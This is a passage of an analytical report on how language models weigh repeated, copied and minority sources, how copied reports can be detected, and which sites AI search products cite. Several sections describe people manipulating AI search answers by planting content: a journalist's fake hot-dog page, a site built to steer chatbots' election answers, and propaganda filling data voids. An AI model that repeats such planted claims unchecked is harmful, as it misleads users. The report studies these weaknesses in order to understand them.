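| Three identical reports, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
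| Three differently worded reports, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical reports, three outlets, with a note that all reprint one story | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates, so they could recognise the lies only through the reports. Copies from three outlets made the two small models much more likely to accept a claim, and the note had almost no effect on them. Llama 3.2 did not respond to three copies from one outlet, although models from the same family did respond to a repeated account in Schuster and colleagues' test. That test made models choose between two claims, while this one asked them to accept or reject a single claim. Both small models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three.

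With minimal reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro was not significantly more likely to accept a claim from three identical reports than from one, but it accepted every claim that appeared in three different wordings. It overreacted to the note. Three reports that reprint one story should be about as convincing as a single report, which the model accepted 64% of the time, but with the note it accepted no claims, not even true ones. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more sensible.

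Gemini 2.5 Pro and phi4 accepted fewer false claims when the three identical reports were attributed to Reuters, AP and BBC News (50% and 55%, respectively) than when they were attributed to invented outlets. This may be reasonable, because rival news organisations would not normally publish identical text.

Repeating one source in different words can persuade models on real questions too. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested this with web pages on disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory. Four models read up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer, either taken from different pages or paraphrased from one page. The models changed their answer on 63% to 68% of the questions when the passages came from different pages, and on 70% to 77% when they were paraphrases. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters,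 different pages changed more answers when there were only one or two passages, but paraphrases overtook them as the number grew.

The comparison may exaggerate the effect of repetition, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and could have made the argument clearer. Repetition also mattered less when the model had first seen one passage on each side. Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed their average answers, but this was a weak test of whether reasoning helps, because they had already answered before they reasoned.

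### What newer models do when the dependence is known

Shao and colleagues tested newer models on a problem with an exact answer. A hidden fact is either yes or no, and two sources each send three reports about it. Each report is right 65% of the time. The prompt specifies which reports share a source and how strongly their accuracy is correlated, so the model has enough information to calculate the right probability.

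The researchers calculated how many independent reports a model treated three agreeing reports from one source as being worth.

| Correlation between reports from one source | Correct weight | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 2.64 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 2.18 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.91 |

In the last row, the second and third reports contain no new information, but Claude Haiku 5.5 counted the three reports almost as if they were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol were within 0.002 of the correct weight at correlations of 0.3 and 0.6, while GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight at both correlations. The two accurate models used some reasoning and the other two used none, which suggests that reasoning helps. But the accurate models are also more capable, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

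Telling a model to count each source only once can make it less accurate. When the reports were independent, Opus and Sol followed this instruction perfectly and so discarded two thirds of the evidence. Their mean squared error rose by 0.044, equivalent to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. The instruction made Haiku more accurate when the reports were fully dependent and less accurate when they were independent.

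The best current models can therefore discount copies correctly when the prompt describes the dependence. On the open web, they would first have to discover that dependence, which this study did not test. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) also distinguishes between identifying a cue and using it. Across 500 scenarios, some models relied more on a source's history, while others responded more to where the evidence came from, when events happened or the order of the documents.

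### How to detect copying

One way to detect copying is to look for shared mistakes. Suppose two websites are each right 80% of the time, and every question has ten equally likely wrong answers. If the sites are independent, they will give the same wrong answer to 0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 10 = 0.4% of the questions. If one copies the other completely, they will give the same wrong answer to 20%. Each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 50. A shared correct answer multiplies them by only 0.8/0.64 = 1.25, because two accurate sites would often agree anyway.

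Truth-discovery algorithms, which estimate what is true from conflicting sources, can use this kind of evidence to avoid counting copies as separate votes. *Integrating conflicting data* (2009), by Dong, Laure Berti-Équille and Divesh Srivastava, presents one such method. According to Shao and colleagues, it infers from the data which sources depend on one another and weights their votes accordingly.

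Shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying on yes-or-no questions, which have only one wrong answer. In our example, each one would multiply the odds by only 5. Independent sites may also share a mistake because it is a popular misconception. An algorithm also has to identify which answers are mistakes, and it can get this wrong if most of the sites copied the same error.

Another approach compares the text itself. Metales and colleagues broke each article into overlapping sequences of five words and linked two articles if they shared at least 60% of their combined sequences. The method caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 600 articles that language models had reworded.

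The researchers therefore also checked what share of the names, dates, figures and quotations in a later report were missing from the earlier one. They treated the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% were new. This caught 81% to 91% of the reworded articles, depending on which model rewrote them, and wrongly flagged 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, probably because journalists usually add details of their own.

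Even an imperfect detector of copied reports can help. The researchers inserted claims into real articles and showed phi4 only one report from each group of detected copies. When the copies were reworded, this filtering cut the share of false claims phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%, and the share of true claims it accepted by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on false claims, but the share of true claims it accepted fell by 10 points, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept those.

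Removing copies made almost no difference when two outlets agreed to publish the same false claim but wrote their own articles. Phi4 accepted 62% of those claims before and 61% after. Publishers that spread one claim across many sites could exploit this weakness by giving each site different details.

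## Which sources do AI search answers cite?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the documents a model would read. AI search products such as ChatGPT with web search, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode find their own documents and link to some of them in their answers. Several teams have audited these products by asking them many questions and recording which sites they cite.

### From question to citation

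*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes how an AI search product usually works. The product first rewrites the question as one or more search queries. A search engine looks these up in its index and returns candidate pages, which a ranking program filters and reorders. A language model then writes an answer from the remaining pages and cites some of them.

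A site can drop out at any of these steps, but an audit of citations records only the result. Suppose a product cites our national newspaper in 40% of its answers about planning and the newsletter in 4%. The search engine might return the newspaper for 80% of the questions and the newsletter for 8%, and the model might cite each one in half of those cases. Or the search engine might return both for 80% of the questions, and the model might cite the newspaper half the time and the newsletter one time in 20. The citation counts would be the same, but the bias would come from the search engine in the first case and from the model in the second. The tests with swapped web addresses avoid this problem because the researchers knew which results the model could choose from.

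*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives some clues about the search step by comparing six AI search products with Google and Bing. When an AI product cited a site that also appeared in the ordinary results for the same query, the site's most common position there was first. AI products therefore seem to share some of the preferences of ordinary search. But three Google products, its search engine, AI Mode and Gemini, differed from one another in at least 30% of their sites. The researchers suspect that the AI products split a question into parts and search for each part separately.

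### Why the audits disagree about concentration

Four large audits have measured how unevenly these products spread their citations. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from users' conversations with 12 models, but looked closely only at the 9% that linked to news outlets. Zhang and colleagues used trending search terms and related questions from the summer of 2025, and some controversial questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. In March 2026, Liu and colleagues asked four English-language and six Chinese products 120 questions.

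| Audit | Published | Sample | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang | July 2025 | 32,865 news citations | Gini index of 0.83 for OpenAI, 0.77 for Perplexity and 0.69 for Google |
| Zhang and colleagues | December 2025 | 55,936 queries | Lower Gini index for all six AI products than for Google or Bing |
| Allaham and Diakopoulos | May 2026 | 2,848 responses | Gini index of 0.68 overall, and from 0.49 (Copilot) to 0.65 (ChatGPT) by product |
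| Liu and colleagues | October 2026 | 17,211 citations | Top 20 sites get 20.5% (DeepSeek) to 70.8% (Wenxin) of citations |

The Gini index is 0 if every cited site gets the same number of citations, and approaches 1 if a single site gets nearly all of them. For U sites, where site i has xᵢ citations and the average is x̄, it is:

G = Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2U²x̄)

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of sites.

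Allaham and Diakopoulos conclude that AI search relies on a somewhat narrow set of sites, while Zhang and colleagues conclude that it cites a wider range than ordinary search. Both can be right, because Allaham and Diakopoulos compare AI search with a perfectly equal spread of citations across sites, while Zhang and colleagues compare it with Google and Bing, which are even more concentrated. The difference between AI and ordinary search was small, though. Only Gemini and Grok differed clearly from both search engines, and they also cited the least, with no links in 38% of Gemini's answers and 82% of Grok's.

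Yang's figures are higher partly because they cover only news. Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%. Allaham and Diakopoulos counted every kind of site. The 25 sites cited most often in their study included few news outlets and together received 23.8% of all citations. Wikipedia, the most cited site, received about 3.6%.

The Gini index also rises when a product cites more obscure sites. If a product cites ten sites ten times each, its index is 0. If it then also cites 90 obscure sites once each, the index rises to 0.43, even though the top ten sites' share of citations falls from 100% to 53%. This is why Perplexity's models had a higher index than Google's in Yang's results, even though the top 20 outlets received a smaller share of citations from Perplexity's models (28.5%) than from Google's (31.9%). Perplexity's models cited 1,430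 outlets, many only once or twice, while Google's cited 881. Citing our newsletter for the first time could therefore make a product look more concentrated.

The index also depends on the size of the sample. If a product gives ten famous sites 5% of its citations each and divides the rest evenly among 500 others, most of the 500 don't appear in a sample of 100 citations, and the index is about 0.37. In a very large sample, it is 0.48. This probably helps explain why Allaham and Diakopoulos found a higher index for the four products together than for any one of them.

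Liu and colleagues' measure, the share of citations that go to the top 20 sites, is easier to interpret. They found that the products often favour different sites, with two products' top-20 lists sharing six or seven sites on average. Some products also strongly favoured their owners' sites. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's sites, which received about 1.8% on the other products. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% to ByteDance's sites, compared with about 1.9% elsewhere. This preference has little to do with accuracy, and popularity alone can't explain it, because the other products had the same sites to choose from. The companies may deliberately promote their own sites, or their search indexes may cover those sites better.

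### Are the cited sites popular?

Concentration is not a measure of popularity, because a product could concentrate its citations on sites that hardly anyone visits. Of these four audits, only Zhang and colleagues' measured web traffic, using Tranco, a ranking of websites in which the most popular site is number 1.

| Product | Median traffic rank of cited sites |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 713 |
| Google | 746 |
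| Perplexity | 1,362 |
| AI Mode | 1,809 |
| Bing | 2,412 |
| Grok | 2,507 |
| Gemini | 3,805 |
| Copilot | 3,912 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every AI product except ChatGPT cites less popular sites than ordinary search does. By these medians, that is true compared with Google, but Perplexity and AI Mode cited sites that were more popular than Bing's. Even Copilot's median site was among the 4,000 most popular in the world, and our newsletter would rank far lower.

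The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish sites that only AI products cited from sites that appeared only in ordinary search. Traffic rank was the most useful feature, and AI products tended to cite less popular sites. The pages they cited were also easier to read.

A site's prominence can be misleading when anyone can post there. Liu and colleagues checked the ten most-cited sites for each product and found that ordinary users could publish on six to ten of them. Reddit was the most-cited site on Google's AI search and Grok, and YouTube was the most cited on Perplexity. Reddit is one of the most visited sites in the world, but whoever wrote a cited post may be unknown.

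An obscure site can also be cited often if it closely matches what people ask. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) discusses the *Washington Post*'s tests of the Ballot Brief, a little-known site that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots tell people about the US midterm elections. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its answers about the election and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in a second round of tests. The reason may be the one Fortunato and colleagues give for ordinary search, that few pages compete to answer a narrow question.

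### Do raters consider the cited sites reliable?

Yang used ratings that combine the judgements of NewsGuard, MBFC and others. By these ratings, 96.2% of the OpenAI models' news sources were high quality, as were 92.2% of Google's and 89.7% of Perplexity's. This is encouraging, but the ratings covered only 81% of the news citations, or about 7% of all citations.

Zhang and colleagues report that AI products did no better than ordinary search on credibility. This doesn't contradict Yang, because ordinary search may also link mostly to reputable outlets. But Zhang's comparison depends heavily on a few sites. It used MBFC's scores, converted to a scale from −10 to 10. Wikipedia scored −0.9 and accounted for nearly a third of the citations to scored sites. Wikipedia's share was 41% for Gemini, which had the lowest average credibility. Bing had the highest average, but 28% of its scored links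 went to bing.com, which scored 6.3. The ranking of products may therefore reflect MBFC's scores for these two sites more than how well each product chooses sources.

Allaham and Diakopoulos ran the cited pages through a program that detects AI-generated text, rather than rating sites. It identified about 16% of the pages as AI-generated, from 7.3% for ChatGPT to 27.8% for Copilot. The true share may be higher, since the program missed 31% of articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated content. AI-generated pages can still be accurate, and the audit didn't measure accuracy. The 25 most-cited sites received almost a quarter of all citations but supplied only 2.9% of the AI-generated pages, so readers could use a site's prominence as a rough guide to avoid such pages.

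Users don't seem to reward better sources. Yang studied 1,534 cases in which a user compared two answers that both cited news and chose the one they preferred. Neither the quality nor the politics of the news sources had a statistically significant effect on the choice. Training a model on such choices would do little to make it favor reliable outlets.

### Partisan sites that resemble local news

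On 25 September 2026, NewsGuard's analysts published an audit in *Politico* of how seven chatbots answered questions about the US midterm elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that resembles a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. The text of 7.7% of the answers named a partisan site and no other source.

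NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells reliability ratings. Its $4.95-a-month browser extension displays those ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini.

NewsGuard chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and wrote prompts that involved them, so the 48.2% also doesn't estimate how often voters will come across these sites. Each chatbot gave 24 answers. ChatGPT cited a partisan site in 17 of them, Copilot and Perplexity in 13 each, Claude in 12, Gemini in 10, Meta AI in 9 and Grok in 7. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the five in between could easily be due to chance.

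Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the left-leaning networks had published much more often during the period. A site with more pages on a topic has more chances to match a query, so the gap could arise without any political bias in the models.

The sites' appearance may also have helped, since two of the models Loru and colleagues studied often gave local news as a sign of reliability. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) describes an earlier NewsGuard report in which models sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them.

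A partisan site that covers only one side's candidates can mislead readers through what it leaves out, even if it describes their plans accurately. (NewsGuard's audit didn't measure errors.) According to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026), one such site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate for Congress. ChatGPT cited the Beacon's network of sites in 19 responses, about half of those in NPR's test. Huo (2026) adds in NPR's own report, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, that Google's products avoided promoting these sites. It is therefore possible to keep them out, though the comparison doesn't show at which step Google did so.

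Real users may also get different citations from those in an audit. Zhang and colleagues used private browsing and switched off ChatGPT's memory so that past use would not affect the results. Tameez (2026) reports in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* that ChatGPT's answers about voting differed significantly in structure when its memory was on, including in how they cited government websites.

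### Is the cited claim correct?

None of the four large audits checked whether the answers were right. Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism did so in an early test in March 2025. They gave eight AI search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite this as one of several tests in which AI search products answered questions they should have declined, or made up links. The products have changed a great deal since then.

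The *New York Times* commissioned a more recent test of AI Overviews, the summaries Google displays above its search results. According to the *Miami Herald*'s version of the article, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a widely used test of factual accuracy. The summaries were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google's Gemini 2 model answered the most complex questions, and 91% in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3.

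beSpacific's *How Accurate Are Google's A.I. Overviews?* quotes the newspaper's finding that more than half of the accurate answers linked to pages that did not fully support them. At 91% accuracy, that would leave fewer than 46 answers in 100 both correct and fully supported. A model can produce a correct but unsupported answer by using a fact learned in training and then citing a page on the same subject, in which case the citation is poor evidence of which source the model relied on.

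Google called the method flawed and pointed to problems in SimpleQA, which OpenAI built, according to Particle.news' *Study Says Google's AI Overviews Miss About 1 in 10 Answers*. Search Engine Land estimates from the 9% error rate that Google may give tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The estimate assumes that every search produces an AI Overview and that ordinary searches are as hard as the test questions, so the true number is probably lower.

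An answer with good-looking citations can still be wrong. For Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 responses from four chatbots to questions about news and everyday matters. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) quotes Forum AI's finding that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Perhaps these answers made more claims and so had more chances to be wrong.

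A chatbot can also cite a poor source without repeating its mistakes. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a joint test with NewsGuard, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media mostly about as often as search engines linked to them. But the chatbots failed less often, even though the standard for search engines seems more lenient. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a false premise, while a search engine failed only if all the relevant links on its first page gave false information. The chatbots may have cited some state media to contradict them, which an audit that only counts links would miss.

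### Do models suggest papers that are already famous?

Models can also suggest academic references from memory, without a search engine, so any preference must come from the model itself. *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias* (2025), by Andres Algaba and colleagues, reports that models prefer highly cited papers more strongly than human authors do. According to *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a review of the research, experiments by Algaba's group also found that models favour papers that are recent, have short titles or appeared in prestigious journals and conferences. The review also reports that biases related to authors' ethnicity, gender and country are weaker in models' suggestions than in human citations, or even slightly corrected.

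Newer models show a similar preference for famous papers. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined references from ten models and kept only the real ones. The typical paper suggested had between 359 citations (Kimi K2.5) and 1,132 (GPT-5 nano), depending on the model. The median paper in the four fields studied had between 50 and 100.

That comparison makes the models look more biased than they are. Suppose a field has 90 papers with 10 citations each and 10 papers with 500 each. The median paper has 10 citations, but 85% of all citations go to the 10 most cited papers. A model that copied human citation habits would usually suggest a paper with 500 citations. Algaba and colleagues made a fairer comparison, with human authors, and still found that the models had a stronger preference for highly cited papers.

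Checking only real references may also inflate the figures. A famous paper's title appears many times in a model's training data, so the model can reproduce it correctly, but it may get an obscure title wrong, and that reference is then not counted. The data fit this explanation: the two models that made up the most references, Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, also gave the real references with the lowest citation counts. A model that suggests only famous papers may be avoiding mistakes, but it will also leave out sound papers that few people have cited.

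## What happens to small sources and minority views?

A sound paper that few people cite is one of several very different kinds of minority source, some of which deserve more trust than the majority and some much less.

### Four kinds of minority

A small organization can be the best authority on its own affairs. For example, a town council's minutes show whether it approved a block of flats, even if no other website links to the minutes.

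A minority of scientists can also turn out to be right. In the early 1980s, the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers. Specialists at the time mostly blamed stress and excess acid. Marshall and Warren won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005.

Sometimes people with little power report something that officials deny. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a polluted river. Residents complained that their tap water was discoloured and smelled of sewage, but the authorities repeatedly dismissed them until academic researchers found alarming levels of lead.

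Many other minority claims are false. For example, conspiracy theorists said that the families of victims of the 2018 Parkland school shooting were hired actors.

| Case | Why little other text agrees | What could show who is right |
|---|---|---|
| The council's minutes | Hardly anyone else writes about the decision | Whether the council is in a position to know |
| Marshall and Warren | Existing textbooks blame stress and acid | Experiments and trials |
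| Flint's residents | Officials deny the problem | Tests of the water |
| The Parkland conspiracy theory | It is false | Witnesses and public records |

In all four cases, little other text agrees with the claim, so a model could not use agreement alone to tell Flint's residents from the conspiracy theorists. None of the checks in the last column depend on how many pages repeat a claim.

### The argument that models shortchange small sources

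We can set out the worry about small sources as an argument:

1. A model gives a claim less weight when little other text agrees with it.
2. On some subjects, little other text agrees with the most accurate sources.
3. On those subjects, the model therefore gives the most accurate sources less weight than they deserve.
4. Those subjects disproportionately concern small places, poor countries, less common languages and groups that publish little.
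5. The model's mistakes therefore fall disproportionately on the people who live in those places, speak those languages or belong to those groups.

Premise 1 describes a tendency. Li and colleagues could create or reverse a model's preference for a source by changing how much other text agreed with it, but the experiments with random tags showed that a model can also learn from a source's record. Premise 2 is true of at least some subjects, and the earlier example of an accurate source and one that copies the majority shows how this can happen. Premise 4 is harder to establish, but there is some evidence for it. Gururangan and colleagues found that a training-data filter gave higher scores to school newspapers from richer and more urban areas.

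### Most fringe claims are false

A critic could accept all of this and still think models should discount minority claims, because most of them are wrong. Equal treatment would create false balance, in which an answer presents two sides as equally credible although the evidence strongly favours one.

Suppose 1,000 claims contradict the majority of the text. Of these, 900 concern well-covered subjects, and 9 of those are right. The other 100 come from small organizations writing about their own affairs, and 90 of those are right. A model that always sides with the majority will be correct on 901 of the 1,000 claims. A model that treats both sides as equally likely and picks one at random will be correct on about 500.

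The critic is therefore right about equal treatment. But the model that always sides with the majority gets only 10 of the 100 questions about small bodies right, which its overall accuracy of 90% doesn't show. A model that accepted what small bodies say about their own affairs, and otherwise sided with the majority, would answer 981 questions correctly. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of research on rarely mentioned facts, similarly warns that common ways of evaluating models obscure their failures on such facts.

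This reply works best when something other than agreement can identify the better source. The council knows how it voted. Flint's residents knew what their water looked and smelled like, though not how much lead it contained. Marshall and Warren are a harder case, since a reader in 1983 had no simple way to tell them from other doctors with unusual theories. A model could reasonably have treated their claim as doubtful at first. We could ask at most that it describe their evidence and change its answer as better evidence arrives, even while older textbooks make up most of the text.

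Wikipedia's editors also have to decide how much space to give minority views, and they follow a rule called "due weight". An article should cover viewpoints in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources, regardless of their popularity with the public. A view that only a tiny minority holds may get no mention in a general article. The rule uses prominence only after editors have excluded unreliable sources, a step that a model would skip if it learned from how often views appear in all its training text.

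Due weight keeps the Parkland conspiracy theory from appearing as a serious account of the shooting. Wikipedia also generally lets an organisation's own website support uncontroversial facts about it, which helps the council. The rule is less helpful in the other two cases. Flint's residents would have needed reliable publications to report their complaints, and Marshall and Warren would have received little space until other specialists took them seriously. Wikipedia accepts this delay because its volunteers are not supposed to decide which minority will prove right.

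### Do models know less about rarely mentioned subjects?

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) provided early evidence that language models are worse at recalling facts that appear in few training documents. For each quiz question, the researchers counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace. The largest version of the open model BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 such documents, and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

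To test whether questions about obscure subjects are simply harder, the researchers deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions and trained a smaller model on the remaining text. On questions that had originally had many relevant documents, this model did much worse than one trained on all the text, which suggests that the documents themselves made the difference. People who could read the background text also did best on the questions with the fewest documents.

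Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to do well on rare facts. Newer models have improved a lot, almost certainly with far fewer parameters than that. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished between storing a fact and recalling it. To test storage, they showed the model the article up to the point where the fact appears and asked it to continue the text or answer a question. To test recall, they asked about the fact in four ways without the article, and the model had to do well on all four.

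The table compares facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of the Wikipedia pages for one model, Gemini 3 Pro.

| | Most-viewed pages | Least-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Stored facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Stored facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

The model had stored nearly all the facts but was worse at recalling the rarer ones. Letting it reason before answering narrowed the gap from about 21 points to 12.5. But even an obscure Wikipedia page is prominent compared with our council's minutes, so the results may not apply to facts that appear only on a small organisation's website.

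A model can know less about obscure subjects without making more mistakes about them. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to state what they knew about a subject and compared their statements with Wikipedia and up to 20 other web documents. GPT-5.4 covered 34% of the reference facts about the least popular subjects and 47% about the most popular. But the documents supported 69% of its statements about the least popular subjects and only 62% about the most popular. DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular subjects by both measures.

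GPT-5.4 may be more cautious about obscure subjects. Or many of its statements about famous subjects may have been true but missing from the 20 documents. The researchers estimate that 20 documents contain only about 41% of the information in 200.

Language models seem to be particularly weak on specialised local knowledge. Badhe and colleagues report that models can do well on standard bar exam questions but often invent answers about local statutes and lower court procedures. Models are probably similarly unreliable on our council's planning rules.

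Searching the web can help, because one good document can replace thousands of training examples. Kandpal and colleagues found that it improved accuracy, although accuracy still depended slightly on how common the subject was. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) explains one reason. Many search systems represent questions and documents as lists of numbers and look for close matches. These systems also struggle with rare names, so they may not find the council's minutes for the model to use. On one set of simple factual questions, they did much worse than an older method based on matching words.

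### Other countries and languages

Badhe and colleagues describe similar gaps between regions. In one test, models ranked American holidays accurately but did substantially worse on important events in regions with less online text, including sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

There is less evidence on news outlets. Of the audits discussed earlier, the one by Mujahid and colleagues found that models judged American outlets better than others, but the one in Bangladesh was too small to confirm this. Models also often decline to rate small outlets.

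A language can have many speakers but little digital text. *Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (2025) argues that this mismatch is a source of injustice, because models may fail to recognise what people contribute in those languages. Developers usually design tokenizers, the programs that split text into pieces, around common languages. These programs break words in less common languages into long strings of fragments, which Badhe and colleagues say makes the text harder to learn from.

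Speakers of different languages can also get different answers to the same factual question. Kay and colleagues describe a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in particular airstrikes. On average, it gave lower figures for a Turkish airstrike when asked in Turkish than when asked in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, and higher figures for Israeli airstrikes when asked in Arabic than when asked in Hebrew. Only one death toll can be correct for each strike, but the comparison doesn't show which language gave the more accurate figures. GPT-3.5 is also an old model.

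### When there is only one page

Small sources can also get too much weight. If only one page covers a subject, a search finds nothing to contradict it, even if the page is obscure. Researchers call a search topic with little or no good information a "data void".

The journalist Thomas Germain demonstrated the problem by claiming on a personal website to be the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. The page took 20 minutes to write and cited a championship that doesn't exist. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), Google's AI Overviews, the Gemini app and ChatGPT were all repeating the claim within 24 hours. Futurism reports that Claude did not repeat it. The other chatbots occasionally noted that the page might be a joke.

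In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain says that a reader who visited the page would see whose website it was and might suspect bias, but people who read only a chatbot's summary could easily miss this. Gizmodo found that Google and ChatGPT later stopped repeating the claim, but by then it had attracted a lot of publicity, which a false page about one town's council probably wouldn't get.

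In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) studied the problem more systematically, using one page of their own for each of 56 topics. Across three AI search products, 31% of answers included content from these pages or a link to them. Only 26.8% of those answers included a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone helped only slightly.

The pages appeared in 42.3% of answers when they were on sites with medium or high visibility. Pages on low-visibility sites appeared in only about 8%, assuming the three levels of visibility were equally common in the test. A small site can therefore supply the answer, but only if a search engine finds it first.

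Data voids can also help honest small sources. If our newsletter is the only publication to report on the block of flats, a chatbot will probably repeat its report. But it might just as easily repeat an anonymous account that made up the council's vote. The newsletter is likely to get too little weight when larger sources contradict it, and the anonymous account may get too much when no other source covers the subject.

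There is some evidence that information voids matter outside experiments. *How to Detect Information Voids Using Longitudinal Data* (2026) found more misinformation when reliable information was scarce during the rollout of Covid-19 vaccines in six European countries. This is a correlation, so the scarcity may not have caused the misinformation.

Researchers disagree about how much data voids explain chatbots' use of Russian propaganda. In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, in 33% of answers. Some feared that Russia was "grooming" models by flooding the web with false stories that would end up in training data. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a small study carried out in April 2025, found that only 5% of 416 answers supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site.

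All 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from prompts about narrow claims. Prompts about false claims that many publications had already debunked produced none. This is evidence against the idea that the models had absorbed Russian propaganda in general, but it doesn't rule out that somebody was deliberately exploiting gaps in coverage. Some of the prompts closely followed stories that somebody had written and Pravda sites had published. An article in Lawfare emphasises deliberate exploitation and describes how false stories spread through fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. The two explanations are compatible, because a propagandist can fill an existing gap.

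### Can a language model commit an injustice?

Flint's residents suffered what the philosopher Miranda Fricker termed "epistemic injustice" in 2007, which means wronging somebody in their capacity as a knower. One form is testimonial injustice, which McWilliams, in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice*, explains as giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice against their identity. Another is hermeneutical injustice, in which society lacks the shared concepts that a group needs to make sense of its experiences.

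Kay and colleagues extend these ideas to generative AI and distinguish four forms:

- **Amplified testimonial injustice:** a model reproduces prejudices from its training data.
- **Manipulative testimonial injustice:** people use a model to create falsehoods that discredit a group.
- **Hermeneutical ignorance:** a model misrepresents a group because it lacks the cultural understanding to interpret that group's experience.
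- **Access injustice:** people get worse information because of who they are, as when a model works poorly in their language.

Kay and colleagues' concept of amplified testimonial injustice comes closest to the argument about small sources. They argue that models are more likely to reproduce the voices that dominate the web, and that this can create a feedback loop that makes those voices still more dominant. This could make models less accurate. In the Flint water crisis, for example, residents were right that their water was unsafe, but officials' statements might outnumber residents' complaints in the training text.

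Kay and colleagues' main example is weaker. In January 2023, NewsGuard prompted GPT-3.5 to write 100 false narratives, including the Parkland conspiracy theory, and it wrote 80 of them. This shows that the model could write such claims on request, but not that it treated them as more credible than the victims' testimony. Kay and colleagues acknowledge that the test was a simulation, not an actual case of injustice.

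A better test would be to attribute the same claim to people with different identities. When Schuster and colleagues did this for gender and age, most models slightly favoured women and older people. They didn't test race, class or dialect, so their results provide little evidence about a case like Flint's.

Fricker's definition is also difficult to apply to machines. According to McWilliams, Fricker considers testimonial injustice morally culpable, but *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow et al., 2025) notes that most writers on AI ethics deny that machines can be moral agents. On that view, the harm remains, but responsibility for it always lies with people. For example, a company is to blame if it knows that its chatbot gives Kurmanji speakers worse information and does nothing about it.

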